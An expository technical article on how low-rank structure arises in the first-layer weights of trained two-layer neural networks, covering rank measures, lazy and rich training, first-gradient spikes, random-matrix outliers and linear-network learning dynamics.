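# Low-rank structure in trained two-layer neural networks: how it arises, and what it means for generalisation and compression

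## Two-layer networks and the ways to measure rank

A two-layer neural network, or one-hidden-layer network, is a function that turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output by the formula

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its own weight vector w_j, adds a number b_j (the bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. A common activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weight vectors are the rows of an m × d matrix W, the first-layer weight matrix. The input enters the formula only through Wx, so W determines which properties of the input can affect the output.

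The rows of W can span at most min(m, d) independent directions, and they normally span that many at the start of training because the initial weights are usually random. Training sometimes leaves W dominated by a few directions, though the formula for f neither requires nor prevents this. A matrix with few directions takes much less memory to store, but a network whose output depends on few input directions may fail when those directions stop being informative.

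### How training moves the weights

Training lowers a loss L, the average error of f over n training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeating the step

W ← W − η∇L(W),

where ∇L(W) holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W, and η is a small step size. The same rule can update the biases and output weights, though many theorems hold the output weights fixed. In the limit of infinitely small steps the weights follow a continuous path that obeys dW/dt = −∇L(W). This limit is gradient flow, and it is often easier to analyse than the separate steps.

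When a model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights usually fit the data equally well. The training method's preference among them is its implicit bias. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, work through the simplest case, linear regression with fewer observations than coefficients, where infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Every gradient step is a weighted sum of the observed inputs, so gradient descent from zero stays in the span of those inputs. It therefore converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm, even though the loss has no term that favours a small norm.

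Weight decay adds such a term openly. The step becomes

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L(W),

with a strength λ. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as minimising L(W) + (λ/2)‖W‖_F², where ‖W‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of W. The equivalence breaks down for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, as Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, explain. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so a penalty inside the loss gets rescaled too, whereas direct shrinking does not.

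How far W moves from its random initialisation during training depends heavily on the scale of that initialisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the model behaves throughout like its linearisation, the first-order expansion of the output in the weights around their initial values. In this regime the weights barely move, and the network acts as a kernel method, which is a linear model on features fixed before training. In the rich regime the weights move enough for the features to depend on the data.

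Laziness sets in when the loss can fall a long way before the derivatives of the output change noticeably. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues derive a sufficient condition, that the quantity

κ = ‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h stands for the network's initial outputs, y for the targets, and Dh and D²h for the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor α makes κ fall like 1/α, provided the initial output stays bounded. If a smooth model starts with output zero, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α over a fixed stretch of suitably rescaled training time. Larger initial weights have the same effect in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the weights of both layers by c multiplies the output by c².

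The effect of the width m on training depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. With the common factor 1/√m and random initial neurons whose average output is zero, training becomes lazy as m grows, but with the factor 1/m it need not, and the weights still move in the infinite-width limit.

An experiment in the same work shows the contrast. It trained a two-layer ReLU network, with initial weights drawn from a normal distribution of variance τ², on a target generated by three neurons. In two dimensions with small τ, the trained neurons lined up with the three target neurons. With large τ, the network also reached nearly zero training loss, but its weights hardly moved and did not reveal the target neurons' directions. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with τ until it reached a plateau, where it equalled that of the linearised model.

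Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the scale of initialisation controls the transition between lazy and rich training for a family of simple linear networks. Most networks fall between these extremes, and Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats richness as a continuous scale. In lazy training, W stays close to its random initial value, so it generally keeps the high rank of a random matrix. Rich training can produce a low-rank W but does not guarantee one.

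### Singular values, and three measures of rank

The singular value decomposition makes "a few directions" precise. It writes any matrix as a sum

W = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, with s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0.

The v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per neuron. W maps the input v_i to s_i u_i, a response of size s_i across the neurons. The s_i are the singular values. Their squares add up to ‖W‖_F², and the largest, s_1, is the spectral norm, the most that W can stretch an input of length one.

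Keeping only the first r terms of the sum gives the best rank-r approximation to W in Frobenius norm, and the squared error is the sum of the discarded s_i². Balzano and colleagues trace the theorem to Schmidt in 1907 or to Eckart and Young in 1936. In 1960 Mirsky extended it to every norm that rotations leave unchanged, including the spectral norm. Storing the approximation as two factors of rank r takes r(m + d) numbers instead of md.

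The rank of W is the number of its non-zero singular values. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change the rank, so a matrix one rounding error away from rank one may have full rank. The exact rank of trained weights therefore carries little information. According to *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the weight matrices of well-trained deep networks nearly always keep full rank, even as their stable rank shrinks.

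Stable rank is ‖W‖_F² / s_1², the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Rudelson and Vershynin introduced it in *Sampling from large matrices* as the numerical rank. It never exceeds the rank, equals it when all the non-zero singular values are the same, and changes little under small perturbations. Even a random matrix has a stable rank below its rank. For independent normal entries, the stable rank is of order min(m, d), and about d/4 if the matrix is large and square.

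Effective rank uses the whole list of singular values. Let p_i = s_i² / ‖W‖_F² be the share of the squared norm that direction i carries. The shares add up to one, like probabilities, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If k directions carry equal shares, the result is k. Roy and Vetterli introduced the idea in *The Effective Rank* in 2007, with p_i proportional to s_i instead of s_i². They interpreted the result as an average number of significant dimensions and noted that its basic properties still hold under a different norm. Morwani, Batra and colleagues use the squares in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Squaring gives large singular values more weight, which lowers the result a good deal.

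The stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, and the effective rank never exceeds the rank. The first inequality holds because each p_i is at most p_1, so the entropy, which is the average of −log p_i, is at least −log p_1. Exponentiating both sides shows that the effective rank is at least 1/p_1, which is the stable rank. *ER-LoRA* (2025) also states this inequality.

These measures can give very different values for the same matrix. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its rank is 100 because all the singular values are non-zero. Its squared Frobenius norm is 100 + 99 = 199, so its stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99. The leading direction has a 100/199 share of the squared norm and each of the others has 1/199, which gives an entropy of about 2.98 and an effective rank of about 19.7. With unsquared singular values, the effective rank would be about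 88. The table compares this matrix with two others of the same size. One has equal singular values, and in the other, an example from Ipsen and Saibaba, each singular value is half the one before.

| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Squared norm kept by the best rank-one approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one hundred times | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 once, 1 ninety-nine times | 100 | 19.7 | 1.99 | 50% |
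| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 100 | 2.1 | 1.33 | 75% |

The second and third matrices have similar stable ranks but differ greatly in how well they compress. Two directions keep 94% of the squared norm of the halving matrix. The matrix with a single large singular value needs 81 directions to keep 90%, because its ninety-nine small singular values are individually negligible but together account for half of its squared norm.

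The norm used to judge the approximation also matters. In spectral norm, the best rank-one approximation to the second matrix has an error of 1, which is 10% of the matrix's norm of 10. In Frobenius norm, the error is √99 against a norm of √199, or 71%. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), a survey of matrix algorithms, gives a case where the zero matrix is almost as good an approximation in Frobenius norm as a rank-one matrix.

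Ipsen and Saibaba also show that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole, which is impossible for ordinary rank. Using their construction, suppose the second matrix is diagonal, with the 10 in its last column. Deleting that column, which removes one input coordinate, raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 99.

Andriianov and colleagues truncated the weight matrices of a language model trained with a penalty that favours low rank. Truncating each matrix to the unsquared version of its effective rank preserved the model's quality, and cutting further degraded it sharply. They rejected stable rank because it can stay near one while many other directions are active. Their models were much deeper than two layers, so the threshold may not hold for two-layer networks, but the objection to stable rank applies to any weight matrix. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022)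 lists several other measures, including the number of singular values above the "elbow" of their plotted curve. The claim that a weight matrix is "low-rank" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure used.

Multiplying W by a nonzero constant changes none of these measures. Weight decay on its own shrinks every singular value by the same factor, so any effect it has on rank must come from its interaction with the gradient of the loss.

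### Four claims about low-rank structure

Even with the measure of rank fixed, "low-rank structure" can mean different things. Four claims about two-layer networks are easy to confuse: that W itself has low rank, that the change in W during training has low rank, that the neurons point in few distinct directions, and that the output depends on few input directions.

A low-rank change does not make W low-rank. For any unit vector u, adding the rank-one matrix 9uuᵀ to the 100 × 100 identity matrix gives the matrix in the worked example above, which has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Low-rank adaptation, a popular way of fine-tuning large models, similarly adds a trainable low-rank matrix to a frozen matrix that generally has full rank.

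Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, found something similar without imposing it. They analysed two-layer networks with K outputs, a smooth activation, fixed output weights and squared error, on inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance. W starts with d equal singular values, so its initial rank and stable rank are both d. When m = d, the initial weights and the first gradient determine a subspace of dimension 2K on each side of W, and the theorem bounds how much any one step can change the rest of the matrix. The bound is tight only if the leading directions of the gradient stay close to where they began and its remaining singular values are small. In experiments that matched the assumptions, the 2K-dimensional block accounted for almost all of the squared change. A change of rank 2K would leave W with rank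 at least d − 2K.

The trained weight matrix W can also have low rank when the change made by training does not. For example, turning the 100 × 100 identity into a matrix of rank one requires a change of rank at least 99. The distinction matters little only when the initial weights are tiny compared with the change, because W is then nearly equal to the change.

If the neurons point in only a few directions, W has low rank, because weight vectors that are all multiples of k fixed vectors span at most k dimensions. For example, *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proves that all neurons with positive output weights end up identical, as do all those with negative ones, so W has rank at most 2. Low rank does not imply few directions, however, because a hundred weight vectors in one plane can all point in different directions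 while W has rank 2.

Neurons with the same weight vector can still have different biases, so counting directions does not count distinct neurons. If every neuron has the weight vector v, then W has rank one, but with different biases b_j each ReLU neuron switches on at a different value of v·x. The network can then compute a piecewise linear function of v·x with up to m bends. Without biases, the neurons would all compute the same function and could be merged into one.

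If W has rank r, then Wx, and therefore f(x), depends only on the component of x in the r-dimensional span of W's rows. If W is only approximately of rank r, replacing it with its best rank-r approximation changes the output of a ReLU network by at most ‖a‖ · s_{r+1} · ‖x‖, where a is the vector of output weights. This bound can be loose when ‖x‖ is large. In the worked example, if the 100 input coordinates are independent with variance one, the leading direction contributes 100 to the average of ‖Wx‖² and the other directions together contribute 99, so the stable rank of 1.99 does not show that one direction determines the output.

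A network's output can depend on only a few input directions even when W has full rank. For example, a network with two-dimensional input can have four ReLU neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), no biases, and output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The first two neurons contribute x_1 to the output and the other two contribute x_2, so f(x) = x_1 + x_2. This output depends on one direction, although W has rank two. The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Morwani and colleagues found that in networks trained in the lazy regime, the effective rank of W stayed high while the predictions depended mostly on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

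### Targets that use few directions

The function that generates the training labels may depend on only a few directions in the input space. A multi-index target has the form g(v_1·x, …, v_k·x), where g can be any function of k numbers and k is usually much smaller than d. When k = 1, it is called a single-index target. If no smaller set of directions can express the same function, the span of v_1, …, v_k is called the principal subspace. For example, the three-neuron target of Chizat and colleagues takes 100-dimensional inputs but depends on at most three directions.

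## How the first gradient steps add a few dominant directions

Gradient descent can start to find the directions of a multi-index target in its first step, because the first gradient of a network with one output and random initial weights is almost a rank-one matrix.

### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

Take a two-layer network without biases, and let the loss be half the average squared error over the n training examples. Write r_i = y_i − f(x_i) for the residual, the part of label i that the network does not yet predict. A gradient step then moves w_j in the direction

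−∂L/∂w_j = (a_j / n) · [r_1 σ′(w_j·x_1) x_1 + … + r_n σ′(w_j·x_n) x_n].

The update to every neuron is therefore a weighted sum of the same n inputs. If the derivative σ′ were a constant μ, the bracket would be the same vector for all neurons, and their updates would differ only by the factor a_j. Stacking the updates as rows would then give

−∇L(W) = μ a (Xᵀr / n)ᵀ,

where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. The right-hand side is a column of m numbers times a row of d numbers, so its rank is one.

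For a nonlinear activation, σ′(w_j·x_i) varies with both the neuron and the example, but it can be split into its average μ and a deviation from that average. If the inputs are standard normal and the weight vectors have length one, every w_j·x_i is a standard normal variable z, so μ = E[σ′(z)] is the same for all neurons. The constant part is an n × m table filled with μ, which has spectral norm μ√(nm). A table of independent deviations with variance one has a spectral norm of only about √n + √m. With n = m = 10,000, that is 10,000μ against 200. The deviations are not exactly independent, but for random weights and a smooth activation they have too little common pattern to add up. If the initial output is also close to zero, r is close to y and

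−∇L(W) ≈ μ a (Xᵀy / n)ᵀ.

The vector Xᵀy/n is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, and it estimates the linear trend of the target. For a single-index target g(v·x) with standard normal inputs, the expected value of this vector is E[z g(z)] times v, where z is a standard normal variable. One gradient step therefore adds a multiple of roughly the same vector to every neuron's weights, and that vector points partly along v unless g has no linear trend.

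This result comes from *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* by Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022). They let n, d and m grow in proportion, with standard normal inputs and labels from a Lipschitz target plus noise. The initial entries of W have variance 1/d and those of a have variance 1/m, and the output weights stay fixed during the step. The activation has three bounded derivatives, a nonzero μ, and mean zero under a standard normal input. With probability tending to one, the difference between the gradient and the rank-one matrix then has spectral norm at most a constant times log²n/√n times that of the gradient.

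### When the new direction stands out

Whether the step visibly changes W depends on its size. Ba and colleagues divide the output by √m and multiply the step by √m to compensate, so that one step gives

W_1 ≈ W_0 + ημ a (Xᵀy / n)ᵀ.

As the network's width m grows, the spectral norm of the random matrix W_0 stays bounded, while its Frobenius norm grows like √m. The added matrix has rank one, so its two norms are equal and of order η. Two step sizes are therefore natural. A constant η makes the step comparable to W_0 in spectral norm, so it can change the largest singular value even though each weight hardly moves. An η of order √m makes the step comparable to W_0 in Frobenius norm, and each neuron's response changes by about as much as its initial size. Larger steps would make the inputs to the activations grow without limit as the width increases.

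Random matrix theory gives the exact point at which the added direction becomes visible. For an m × d matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the distribution of the squared singular values when m and d are large. The singular values fill the interval from |1 − √(m/d)| to 1 + √(m/d). This continuous mass is the bulk. Now add a rank-one matrix of strength θ, meaning that its only nonzero singular value is θ. If θ is below (m/d)^(1/4), the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, and nothing in the list of singular values reveals the addition. Above that threshold, one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at

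s_1 = √((1 + θ²)(m/d + θ²)) / θ.

This change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, and the isolated singular value is called an outlier. The matrix added in a gradient step depends on the data and on W_0, so the classical theorems do not apply to it directly. Ba and colleagues proved that the same formula holds for W_1 when η is constant, and that the bulk keeps its shape.

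When the matrix is square (m = d), the bulk of the singular values runs from 0 to 2, the threshold is θ = 1, and an addition above the threshold produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ. An addition of strength 0.9 therefore leaves the largest singular value at 2, while one of strength 2 moves it to 2.5. Above the threshold, the squared cosine between the added input direction and the top singular vector v_1 is 1 − 1/θ², which rises gradually from zero at the threshold to 0.75 at θ = 2.

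The added direction is only an estimate of the target's linear trend. Without label noise, the squared length of Xᵀy/n tends to c² + (d/n)·E[f*(x)²], where f* is the target and c is the size of its linear part. The second term comes from the finite number of examples. For a linear target of variance one and n = 4d, the two terms are 1 and 0.25, so the trend accounts for 80% of the squared length. At θ = 2, the squared cosine between v_1 and the true direction is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the target has no linear part, c is zero but θ is still nonzero, so a large enough step still produces an outlier whose direction is pure sampling noise.

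W keeps its full rank throughout. The table gives approximate values for a 1000 × 1000 matrix before the step, after a step of constant size, and after a step with the same Frobenius norm as W_0.

| Strength θ of the step | Largest singular value | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Squared norm kept by the best rank-one approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1000 | 607 | 250 | 0.4% |
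| 2 | 2.5 | 1000 | 605 | 161 | 0.6% |
| 31.6 | 31.7 | 1000 | 49 | 2.0 | 50% |

The constant-size step produces a clear outlier, but W is no more compressible than before. Even after the large step, half of the squared norm remains in the random bulk. If W had 100,000 rows and columns and the step had the same relative size, the stable rank would still be 2, but the effective rank would be about 490. The rank-one step dominates the initial weights only when they are tiny, and the stable rank then falls sharply at once.

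The two step sizes also lead to different test errors. Ba and colleagues took one step on W, refitted the output weights on fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a squared-norm penalty), and computed the test error for single-index targets. With a constant η and an odd activation, the step lowered the error compared with the random initial features whenever both the activation and the target had a linear part, but the network still could not beat the best linear function of the input. With η of order √m, the network could beat that function for certain targets. Moniri, Lee and colleagues, in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, likewise find that under a constant step size the outlier carries information only about the linear part of the target.

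### Inputs with a dominant direction

These results assume that inputs vary equally in all directions, which is rarely true of real data. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) allows the inputs to have a much larger standard deviation, of order n^ν, along one direction q. The variances along the remaining directions may also be unequal.

A dominant direction q in the inputs undermines the averaging step in the derivation. If every input has a large component along q, then w_j·x_i depends strongly on that component, and the deviations of σ′ from its average share a pattern across examples. The deviations therefore no longer cancel, and they add a second rank-one matrix with input direction q. For activations with two continuous derivatives, the gradient is close to rank one if ν is below 1/4 and close to rank two if ν is between 1/4 and 1/2, subject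 to conditions on W, the residuals and the other variances. If ν is 1/2 or more, the gradient can again be close to rank one, but with input direction q.

ReLU strengthens the second matrix. ReLU's derivative is either 0 or 1, so when q dominates, the deviation for neuron j and example i is +1/2 if their components along q have the same sign and −1/2 otherwise. This regular pattern gives the matrix a spectral norm of order n. In simulations with n = 750, d = 1000 and m = 1250, the part of the gradient that depends on the residuals was much weaker for ReLU than for its smooth approximations.

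Both cases occur in image data. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated ν at about 0.78 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the leading part of the gradient followed the dominant input direction. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they used features from a pretrained network and estimated ν at about 0.36, and the leading part followed the residuals instead. Adding noise of variance 100 to the MNIST inputs weakened the direction that follows the inputs and strengthened the one that follows the residuals. A dominant direction in the gradient, and hence in W, may therefore reflect how the inputs vary and carry little information about the labels.

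The factor in front of the sum over neurons also affects whether the leading direction of the gradient stays stable during training. With the factor 1/m, the initial output is close to zero, so the residuals nearly equal the labels, and the leading direction stayed stable in simulations by Sonthalia and colleagues. With 1/√m, the initial output is as large as the labels, and in their simulations the leading direction followed Xᵀr and turned as the residuals r changed. Sonthalia and colleagues consider an earlier prediction by Moniri and colleagues for this case to be wrong.

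### What a second step adds

A single step can add only one direction, even when the target depends on several. The second step can add more because the first changes the derivatives σ′(w_j·x_i). Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyse this for standard normal inputs, a polynomial activation of degree L, and a target that is a sum of single-index functions along perpendicular directions. Their loss measures the correlation between outputs and labels, so the gradient contains the labels instead of the residuals.

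Write β for the vector Xᵀy/n from the first step. After that step, the input to neuron j is its random initial part plus a multiple of η_1 a_j (β·x). Averaging σ′ over the random part no longer gives a constant. It gives a polynomial in η_1 a_j (β·x), and each power k of this polynomial contributes a rank-one matrix to the second gradient. Its entries across neurons are proportional to a_j^(k+1), and its input direction is

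β_k = (1/n) · [y_1 (β·x_1)^k x_1 + … + y_n (β·x_n)^k x_n].

For k = 0 this is the linear trend again. Higher powers give new directions, but their contributions shrink quickly because each a_j is only of order 1/√m. If the two step sizes grow like m^α₁ and m^α₂, with exponents between 0 and 1/2, then the k-th contribution to W has a spectral norm of order

m^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)).

It stands out from the bulk of W_0 only if the exponent is nonnegative, so the second step adds ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ new directions, capped at L − 1. For example, α₁ = α₂ = 0.2 gives a ratio of 2/3 and therefore no new directions, while α₁ = α₂ = 0.4 gives four if the activation has a high enough degree. Whenever α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, two steps on the same data change W in the same way as one step of size η_1 + η_2, up to an error that vanishes in spectral norm.

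The result also depends on whether the second step reuses the first step's examples. Suppose the target is (v·x)³ − 3(v·x), which has no linear trend under standard normal inputs. The first step then adds only noise. But β is a sum over the training examples, so for each example x_i in that sum, β·x_i contains the term ‖x_i‖² y_i / n, which is about (d/n) y_i. If the second step reuses the batch, β_2 therefore includes a sum over y_i³ x_i. The cube of this target does have a linear trend, and the inner product of β_2 with v tends to 324(d/n)². If the second step uses fresh examples, the term (d/n) y_i is absent, and the inner product tends to zero for every k. Moniri and Hassani prove that two steps on separate batches never align W with a target direction that has no linear part.

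Their simulation used this cubic target with n = 40,000, d = 14,000, m = 20,000, a tanh activation, and exponents 0.3 and 0.4. W had one outlier after the first step and two after the second. The formula allows two new directions here, but the one for k = 1 vanishes because tanh is an odd function, leaving the direction for k = 2 and the outlier from the first step. The second singular vector aligned with v when the batch was reused, but no singular vector did with a fresh batch.

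### Several outputs and a fixed subspace

A network with K outputs has K residuals for each example and K sets of output weights. The single-output derivation applies to each output, so the first gradient is a sum of K nearly rank-one matrices and has rank about K. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also covers the rest of training, but with a fixed block of dimension 2K instead of K.

The number 2K comes from counting directions on both sides of W. The first gradient has K leading directions in input space and K leading directions across the neurons. The initial W maps K input directions onto those neuron directions. The two sets of input directions together span at most 2K dimensions. The leading part of the first gradient has no effect on the other d − 2K input directions, and the initial W maps them to neuron directions that the leading part also does not affect.

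Beyond the earlier set-up, the theorem requires fewer than d/2 outputs and at least as many neurons as inputs. The activation must be zero at zero and have bounded first and second derivatives, the errors must stay bounded during training, and the step size must be small. The common initial singular value ε must also be small compared with a measure of how strongly inputs and labels correlate. The bound on changes outside the block is tightest early in training, because the leading directions of the gradient have hardly turned, and late in training, because the gradient becomes small. A corollary makes this bound explicit, but it assumes that the gradient decays geometrically, which was observed but not proved.

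Smoothness matters because the initial weights are small, which keeps w_j·x close to zero. There, a smooth activation has a derivative close to σ′(0) for every neuron and example, so replacing the derivative with a constant introduces little error. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the weights are, so even the first update can have a sizeable part outside the block. Xu and colleagues trained six four-layer networks on artificial data with 32 input dimensions and four classes. In the first layer, the d − 2K middle singular values and their directions changed noticeably less with the smooth activations ELU, GELU and SiLU than with ReLU and two of its variants.

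The pattern was weaker but still present under more ordinary conditions. In four-layer networks trained on unprocessed inputs with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, most of the change still fell within the predicted blocks. The share was smaller with the optimisers Adam and Muon than with stochastic gradient descent.

If training changes only a small block of weights, a network might not need the rest. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing each large hidden matrix with a 2K × 2K matrix. They also added one trainable matrix that maps the input down to 2K dimensions and another that maps the last small layer back up. For a three-layer network with 784 inputs and 784 neurons per layer, this cuts the number of trainable weights from 1.2 million to 40,000.

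On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing in ten classes, a small four-layer network had nearly the same test loss and accuracy as the full one throughout 1,500 passes through the data, provided its two outer matrices started in the subspace computed from the first gradient. When they started in a random subspace of the same dimension, the small network got stuck at a clearly worse solution.

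The CIFAR-10 test replaced only the three-layer classifier at the end of VGG-16, an image network with pretrained earlier layers, with a smaller one. When all layers trained together, the small classifier was nearly as accurate as the full one, though it needed noticeably more passes through the data. When the pretrained layers stayed fixed, it fell short by about 5–10%, and doubling the dimension to 4K noticeably narrowed the gap. Classifiers that started in a random subspace did no better than guessing.

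These tests go further than the theorem because they remove the part of the initial weights that training would have left unchanged. The networks could reach similar accuracy without that part, but this does not show that the fully trained matrices had low rank. All the tests used small models with more than two layers.

### Outliers later in training

Following the singular values over many steps is harder than analysing the first one or two, because each update depends on the random initial weights through all the previous updates. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives equations that account for this dependence. The equations apply to very wide nonlinear networks trained for a fixed number of steps with a fixed batch size, and scaled so that features keep changing as the width grows. In that limit, the bulk of a hidden weight matrix's singular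 values never changes. A condition on a finite matrix determines where the outliers lie at each step, and therefore when the first one separates from the bulk. Richer training makes the outliers stronger.

The nonlinear theory covers matrices between two wide layers, so it is only suggestive for the first layer of a two-layer network. The same work also covers linear networks whose width, input dimension and sample size are comparable, where one outlier emerges per output. Width has little effect on how soon these outliers emerge under the feature-learning scaling, but a strong effect under the scaling that leads to lazy training. In convolutional networks with widths from 256 to 2,048 trained on CIFAR-10, a few singular values separated from an otherwise stable bulk over thousands of steps.

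An outlier can also disappear after it emerges. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyses a linear model that learns a rank-one target matrix from noisy labels. The data have singular value 1 in half of the input directions and a smaller value, such as 0.1, in the other half. With a value of 0.1, gradient flow learns the strong directions a hundred times faster than the weak ones. The target therefore shows up early as an outlier, here an eigenvalue of the weight matrix plus its transpose. Meanwhile, the model slowly fits the label noise in the weak directions, where least squares magnifies it tenfold. This widens the bulk until it absorbs the outlier, and the top eigenvector then no longer indicates the target direction.

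For these values and as many examples as input dimensions, no outlier ever appears if the target strength θ is below about 1.7. Somewhat stronger targets, including θ = 6, produce a temporary outlier, and the strongest produce a permanent one. Temporary outliers do not occur when all input directions are equally strong. The division into three cases is a conjecture based on numerical solutions of the model's equations, but simulations with a continuous range of input strengths showed the same three cases.

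Coeurdoux and colleagues saw the same sequence in a two-layer tanh network trained on the same kind of data. An outlier aligned with the target separated from the bulk in both layers at the same time, and both outliers later merged back into the bulk. In a small attention model, one weight matrix had outliers perpendicular to the target direction. The number of outliers in a trained matrix therefore depends on when training stopped, and an outlier alone does not prove that the network has learned the target.

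Describing the spectrum as a fixed bulk with a few outliers also fails for networks with very many outputs. When Lauditi and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, a large image classification task, the bulk of an early hidden matrix shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail beyond its original edge. The change was more pronounced in language models trained on four billion tokens. These models had about 50,000 outputs, one for each possible next token, and layers at most 1,536 neurons wide.

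This is probably because, in the derivation for K outputs, each output contributes roughly one rank-one matrix to the gradient. When there are as many outputs as neurons, the update therefore no longer has low rank compared with W. Lauditi and colleagues showed that a single gradient step changes the shape of the whole bulk in linear networks where the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width, though they have not extended the calculation to further steps. The bulk can also change over the course of training in networks with a single output, since two-layer networks with quadratic activations can end up with heavy-tailed spectra.

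## Small initial weights: when neurons align and when they do not

When the initial weights are tiny, a low-rank change during training makes W itself nearly low-rank. Small initial weights favour low rank in linear networks, but in ReLU networks this depends on which neurons are active on which training examples.

### Linear networks learn one direction at a time

A two-layer linear network has no activation function and computes f(x) = AWx, where A is a K × m matrix of output weights. Only the product AW affects the output, so training fits a single matrix by adjusting its two factors. This model is called matrix factorisation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved its training equations for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

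Let M be the average of y_i x_iᵀ over the training examples. With whitened inputs, the squared-error loss is ½‖M − AW‖_F² plus a constant, and gradient flow gives

dW/dt = Aᵀ(M − AW) and dA/dt = (M − AW)Wᵀ.

Write the singular value decomposition of M as a sum of terms s*_i u_i v_iᵀ. Suppose that W starts as a sum of terms β_i r_i v_iᵀ and A as a sum of terms α_i u_i r_iᵀ, where the r_i are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per neuron. Then AW is the sum of α_i β_i u_i v_iᵀ. Substituting these sums into the equations shows that the directions never change and that each pair of numbers evolves separately:

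dα/dt = β(s* − αβ) and dβ/dt = α(s* − αβ).

These equations keep α² − β² constant. If the weights start balanced, meaning α = β, they stay balanced, and the singular value s = αβ of the product obeys

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s).

While s is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s*, and it later levels off at s*. Starting from s_0, it reaches half its final size at time

t = ln((s* − s_0)/s_0) / (2s*).

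For s_0 = 10⁻⁶, this time is about 1.9 if s* = 4 and about 6.9 if s* = 1. The table is for a network with two input dimensions and these two target values. Because the weights are balanced, the singular values of W are the square roots of those of AW.

| Time | Singular value of AW with s* = 4 | Singular value of AW with s* = 1 | Stable rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2 |
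| 1 | 0.003 | 0.000007 | 1.002 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.00004 | 1.00002 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.003 | 1.0007 |
| 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

W is close to rank one for most of the first six time units, including at t = 1, when both singular values are still tiny. The low rank is temporary here because the target has rank two. In a larger network, the directions the target does not use have s* = 0, so their singular values never rise above their initial size, and W ends with approximately the same rank as M.

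The separation comes from the factor s in front of the bracket, which exists only because the network has two layers. If gradient flow trained the product as a single matrix, the equation would be ds/dt = s* − s. Both singular values would reach half their final size at about t = 0.69, and their ratio would stay near four to one.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights, without the matching directions that the derivation assumes. The formula approximated both a linear network and a tanh network well on the same task, though they expected its accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed that the factor s does not require whitened inputs or squared error. For any analytic loss and balanced initial weights, each singular value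 of AW changes at a rate of 2s times the component of the negative gradient along its singular vectors. With N layers, the factor becomes N s^(2−2/N), which separates large and small singular values more sharply as depth increases.

### Small norm or small rank

With whitened inputs, only AW = M minimises the loss. When many matrices fit the data, the training method affects which one is found. This is the case in matrix completion, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from some of its entries.

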